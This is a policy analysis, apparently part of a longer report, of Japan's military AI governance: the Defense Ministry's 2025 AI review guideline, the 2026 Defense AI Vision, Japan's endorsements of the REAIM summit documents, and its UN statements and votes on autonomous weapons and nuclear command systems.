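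The guideline covers only machine learning, a limit that comes from the 2024 strategy. The ministry reasoned that machine learning needs precautions against biased data that older, rule-based software does not. That argument is fair for B-3 but much weaker for A-2, because a rule-based weapon can also operate without human involvement. Japan's general policy and international law would still apply to such a weapon, but the guideline's review would not.

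The Japan Times raised two further problems. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure. The guideline's effectiveness also depends on how much AI data companies disclose, and they may regard that data as intellectual property.

The guideline partly addresses both. It separates the reviewers from the project office, includes legal experts and allows the technical reviewers to consult outsiders. Under B-4, the project must also make its data, methods and algorithms clear enough to verify and name someone who is accountable. This also covers contractors. But the outside experts only give opinions, and only when the ministry asks. The guideline also doesn't specify what reviewers should do if a company refuses to disclose its data. A rule that no project can pass without the necessary records would be stronger.

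### What changed in 2026

The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027 makes the omission of purchased systems more serious. *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026) puts AI first among the ministry's priorities. The ministry wants a decision support system for its joint operations command that would combine data quickly and help select targets. To get it early, the ministry plans to use existing foreign technology. It also wants to buy attack drones and become the world's leading user of uncrewed systems.

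A system that helps select targets is the kind of AI that most needs legal review. But the guideline may not apply if the ministry buys the system largely ready-made, although adapting the software for Japanese use might count as development. The ministry could still choose to review it in the same way. The guideline would clearly matter more for other items in the request, such as research on launching missiles from uncrewed underwater vehicles, if they use machine learning.

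On 27 November 2026 the ministry published a new policy, the Defense AI Vision. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reports that it calls for wider use of AI under five principles and states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". *กลาโหมญี่ปุ่นเปิดวิสัยทัศน์* (2026), from the Thai news agency InfoQuest, describes the Vision as an update of the 2024 strategy and finds it clearer about human command than the older text, which required only human involvement. The wording has improved, but humans can bear ultimate responsibility even when a machine chooses individual targets, so A-2 remains the more specific restriction.

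In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, the Japanese journalist 小島 (Kojima, 2026) considers the 2024 strategy somewhat restrained and the Vision more ambitious, because the Vision presents AI as a way to change how Japan uses its defense capabilities. The ministry still repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

The Vision is also relevant to the problem of company data. The ministry wants to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier and to keep enough expertise in Japan to evaluate AI, manage data and improve or stop systems. Officials with that expertise would not have to rely on a contractor's account of how a product works. Kojima doubts that this will be easy, because Japanese and American organisations rely so widely on a few US companies.

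The ministry called its 2025 guideline a "living document" and promised to update it as needed, but the first version still appears to be the only one. The test that a Japanese autonomous weapon must pass is public, but the ministry does not appear to have published any review results, not even the number of projects it has reviewed or cancelled, so outsiders cannot tell whether any project has failed.

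## What Japan has supported at the REAIM summits and the United Nations

In the Declaration, Japan promised to promote responsible military AI to other governments. It has done this mostly by supporting initiatives that other states led. Japan endorsed the outcome documents of all three REAIM summits and has backed most UN work on military AI, but in 2025 it abstained on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

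The Dutch and South Korean REAIM summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, whereas only governments can endorse the US-led Declaration. Each summit produces a new document inviting governments and others to act. Unlike the Declaration, these documents contain no general pledge to implement them.

| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–16 February 2023 | 9–10 September 2024 | 4–5 February 2026 |
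| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States present | 80 at the government meeting | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing | 57 | 61 | 45 on Spain's list |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Japan | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

No public record appears to show who represented Japan at any of the summits or what they said. Japan's endorsements are the only firm evidence of its position.

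### The Hague and the Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates at the first summit. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes about 25 public panels over two days and a closed meeting of governments, many of which sent ministers. The organisers did not invite Russia.

The states that endorsed the Call to Action agreed to continue a global dialogue that includes people outside government, to build knowledge and to share good practice. Just Security found the text "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and less ambitious than the first version of the Declaration.

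The Call's vague wording probably helped persuade China to endorse it, though China has never endorsed the Declaration. It also made the commitments easy to keep, since a government could fulfil most of them by attending the next conference. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the Call.

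### Seoul and the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, after regional workshops earlier in 2024. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported the text. The Japan Times (2024) lists Russia among the participants that refused to back it, but according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), the organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. China, India and Israel attended but declined to sign.

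The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) names Japan as a supporter of the Blueprint and reprints all 20 of its points. The points cover AI's effects on peace and security, its responsible use and its future governance.

On peace and security, the endorsing states accept that AI can make forces more precise and help them protect civilians, but also that it could contribute to arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and lower the threshold for conflict. They single out five uses: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This list is more helpful than the Declaration's undefined "high-consequence applications" because it clearly includes targeting aids.

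In point 5, the endorsing states stress the need to stop governments and terrorists from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and they want AI to support disarmament and arms control. They also call it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Negotiators had removed almost exactly this clause from the Declaration a year earlier. The Blueprint adds that the clause is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", apparently to reassure states that had feared legitimising nuclear arms. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and intelligence that leaders rely on. A president who orders a strike because of a machine's false alarm has little more than formal control of the decision. By endorsing the Blueprint,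 Japan supported a commitment on nuclear weapons that the Declaration lacks.

On responsible use, the Blueprint sets out six principles:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those from bias.
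- Humans should stay appropriately involved, including through measures on human judgment and control over the use of force.
- Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

The Blueprint's principle on human involvement is stronger than anything in the Declaration's final text. But the Blueprint is weaker on testing, since its endorsers commit only to further discussion of measures such as testing, monitoring and training. They also "encourage" effective legal reviews without committing to conduct any.

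The Blueprint's points on future governance mostly concern keeping the discussion open to countries with less expertise and helping them take part. The endorsing states also want more work on how armed forces collect, store, share and delete data. They favour a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", a phrase that Japan has since adopted. The Blueprint acknowledges the Declaration by name and describes the various initiatives as complementary.

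The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that China stayed out because it did not want to limit its military AI while US chip restrictions were already holding it back, and because it prefers UN processes to ones it sees as Western. At the summit, China pointed to its own governance initiative of October 2023. Its decision meant that Japan no longer had a shared text with its most powerful neighbour, which was the one advantage the Call to Action had over the Declaration.

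### The problem of resources

Experts told The Japan Times that nothing guaranteed the endorsing states would follow a non-binding text. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary by Manoj Harjani published by the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that the Blueprint will achieve little unless governments pay to carry it out. The Blueprint gives no guidance on implementation and creates no body to help with it. Many governments could not follow it unaided, since only a few have the capacity to conduct legal reviews of new weapons.

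Harjani proposes working groups led by the summit's co-hosts, money for the expert commission that the Netherlands set up after the first summit, and more regional meetings. Japan has not publicly committed resources of this kind. In its 2025 UN paper, it promised to strengthen international cooperation to reduce the knowledge gap between countries, but it named no budget, programme or partner and offered only to use opportunities to exchange views.

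By January 2025, the only Southeast Asian countries that had endorsed the Blueprint were Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines. Japan's Ministry of Defense has since developed its own legal and policy review, so it could do more at modest cost by training officials from other countries in the region and sharing anonymised examples.

### A Coruña and the Pathways to Action

Spain hosted the third summit, which the organisers had planned for the second half of 2025. Counts of its endorsers vary because states continued to join afterwards. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, reports that 35 of the 85 states present signed at the summit. By 26 February the total had reached 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

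The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Japan. The list is undated and alphabetical, so it does not show whether Japan endorsed the document at the summit or later. Endorsements after the summit made the fall in support smaller, but 45 is still well below the 61 at Seoul.

The United States refused to endorse the document, probably in part because of the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. Under that strategy, Ariga writes, the department plans to put the newest AI models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The department also accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. This is hard to reconcile with the document's recommendation to assess risks before deployment.

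China also declined to join the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, presented China's own concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence".

Japan therefore endorsed a text that its main ally had declined to support. Ariga thinks that some governments hesitated because they were unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing. Japan's decision shows that its support for REAIM did not depend on American participation. It was not an especially brave decision, because the text is not binding and Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia and South Korea also endorsed it.

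#### What the document contains and leaves out

The REAIM Pathways to Action has 28 points and is more practical than the Blueprint. Its recommendations for governments include:

- assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and updating the assessments as conditions change;
- giving operators and commanders a structured period of training before they use a system in operations;
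- writing testing requirements into procurement as well as policy and doctrine;
- keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and investigating after operations;
- naming a responsible official, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

Several of these would fill gaps in Japan's 2025 guideline, and the point on procurement is directly relevant to the ministry's planned decision support system. Under the Pathways, such systems should support human judgment, not replace it.

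The Pathways has no clause on nuclear weapons or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An expert commission linked to REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS is not surprised by the omission, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why they would resist a treaty, but not why the Pathways lacks even the Blueprint's political language, which the United States, Britain and France had all supported. The Pathways builds on the Blueprint and withdraws nothing from it, so Japan can still cite the earlier clause.

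The Pathways also omits the commission's proposals for a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes this to the cost of running new bodies. The document does not mention the Declaration either, although it names UN resolutions and the CCW expert group in a passage on developments since the Seoul summit. Given the period covered, the omission is not necessarily a snub, but it suggests that the Declaration had produced little worth noting since then.

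#### Whether REAIM will continue

The summit ended with no indication of a fourth. RSIS argues that a future summit should focus less on new documents and more on concrete safeguards. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a UNIDIR report on five regional consultations in 2025, Afina found that many states would rather hold discussions between governments at the UN. Participants also saw a need to work more closely with industry, which is a reason to keep REAIM, since it includes companies.

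Ariga is concerned that countries like Japan may end up using AI systems that have not gone through the safeguards they publicly support, a problem that another summit might not solve. Allied forces need AI systems that work together, so these countries have reason to adopt American technology and may then depend on American updates and testing. Ariga compares this dependence with that of foreign F-35 operators, who rely on software that the United States controls.

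Ariga proposes that US partners use their importance in the chip and AI supply chain as leverage. They could agree on common requirements for testing, audits and incident reports, and make these a condition of joint projects and procurement. This would give the REAIM principles some force, but allies would risk losing access to technology they want, and Ariga does not show that they would accept that risk.

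### Japan's case at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI beyond LAWS. Japan submitted its 2025 UN paper in response.

In it, Japan supports the propositions that existing international law applies throughout the life of an AI system, that armed forces should use AI responsibly, and that humans bear responsibility for the use and effects of AI. It also repeats Ishikane's call for transparency. Much of the rest follows the Blueprint closely, including the passages on weapons of mass destruction and the possible benefits of AI.

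Japan is most distinctive in its concern for innovation. It argues that civilian and security technologies have become extremely difficult to tell apart, and that treating particular AI technologies as a problem could discourage civilian research. This is a good argument against restricting a technique such as image recognition, which hospitals and carmakers also use, but a weaker one against rules on military conduct. For example, requiring a person to approve each attack would not prevent companies from developing medical scanners.

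Japan made similar points at an informal meeting of Security Council members in April that year. Ambassador 御巫 (Mikanagi, 2025) spoke of an "urgent need" for more discussion and cooperation on responsible military AI, and stressed compliance with international humanitarian law.

At an open debate on 25 September, Akahori Takeshi, a senior deputy foreign minister, spent much of his speech on the Hiroshima AI Process, a mainly civilian initiative that Japan had helped to launch (Akahori, 2025, *Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi*). On military AI, he named misuse and unintended escalation as risks and called for practical efforts towards responsible use, but did not mention REAIM or the Declaration.

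### How Japan voted

Japan's votes show its position more clearly than its speeches do, especially where it differed from the United States:

| Resolution | Result | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, military AI (2024) | 159 for, 2 against | For | Unclear |
| 80/58, military AI (2025) | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Almost certainly for |
| LAWS (2025) | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Almost certainly for |
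| 80/23, AI in nuclear command systems (2025) | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against | Abstained |

The 2025 vote totals come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which names every state that voted against or abstained on Resolution 80/58 and the LAWS resolution. Japan is not among them, so it voted in favour unless it missed the votes.

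Resolution 80/58 mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation feared a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Japan shares some of this concern about innovation but evidently did not see the talks as much of a threat.

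The LAWS resolution urged the CCW expert group to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". This fits Japan's stated support for the CCW talks. Progress has remained slow. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in November 2026 ended without a firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

Resolution 80/23 is harder to reconcile with Japan's record. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Japan had already endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in the Blueprint and, in its 2025 UN paper, had repeated Ishikane's appeal to other nuclear-armed states to match the American, British and French promise on the subject.

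Japan explained its abstention on the draft in committee on 3 November. According to the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament's *Japan Explanation of Vote (Cluster 1)* (2025), it abstained because of AI's "risks and opportunities" and the need to balance them. Japan also praised Mexico, which had led work on the text, and offered to continue the dialogue. The UN's account of the final vote in December does not list the states that abstained, but Japan gave no sign that it would change its position.

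Japan's explanation is weak. The resolution did not make states choose between opportunity and safety, because a state can use AI to process warning data faster and still keep people in control. Japan might have had better reasons, since the resolution covers whole command and communications systems, while the Blueprint covers actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. A "demand" is also stronger than a shared political statement.

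Alliance politics may have mattered too, because Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and the United States, Britain and France all voted against the resolution. Japan did not mention any of these reasons. By abstaining, it avoided joining its allies in opposition but missed a chance to use the most widely attended forum available to support a principle it had asked nuclear-armed states to adopt.

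### The Geneva exchange

The talks arranged under Resolution 80/58 took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Governments and non-governmental organisations took part.

In *Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko* (2026), Ichikawa welcomed the inclusion of industry and repeated Japan's call for flexible, balanced and realistic governance. Ichikawa also stressed the value of helping other countries build expertise and sharing good practice, and cited the defense ministry's 2024 strategy, which requires human involvement, as an example from Japan.

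The 2025 guideline, by then a year old, would have been a better example because other governments could have studied or criticised its review procedure. Ichikawa did not mention the guideline, the Declaration or the REAIM documents in this opening statement, though Japan may have raised them in later sessions. Japan may soon have another opportunity, since ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN was starting a new effort on the subject.
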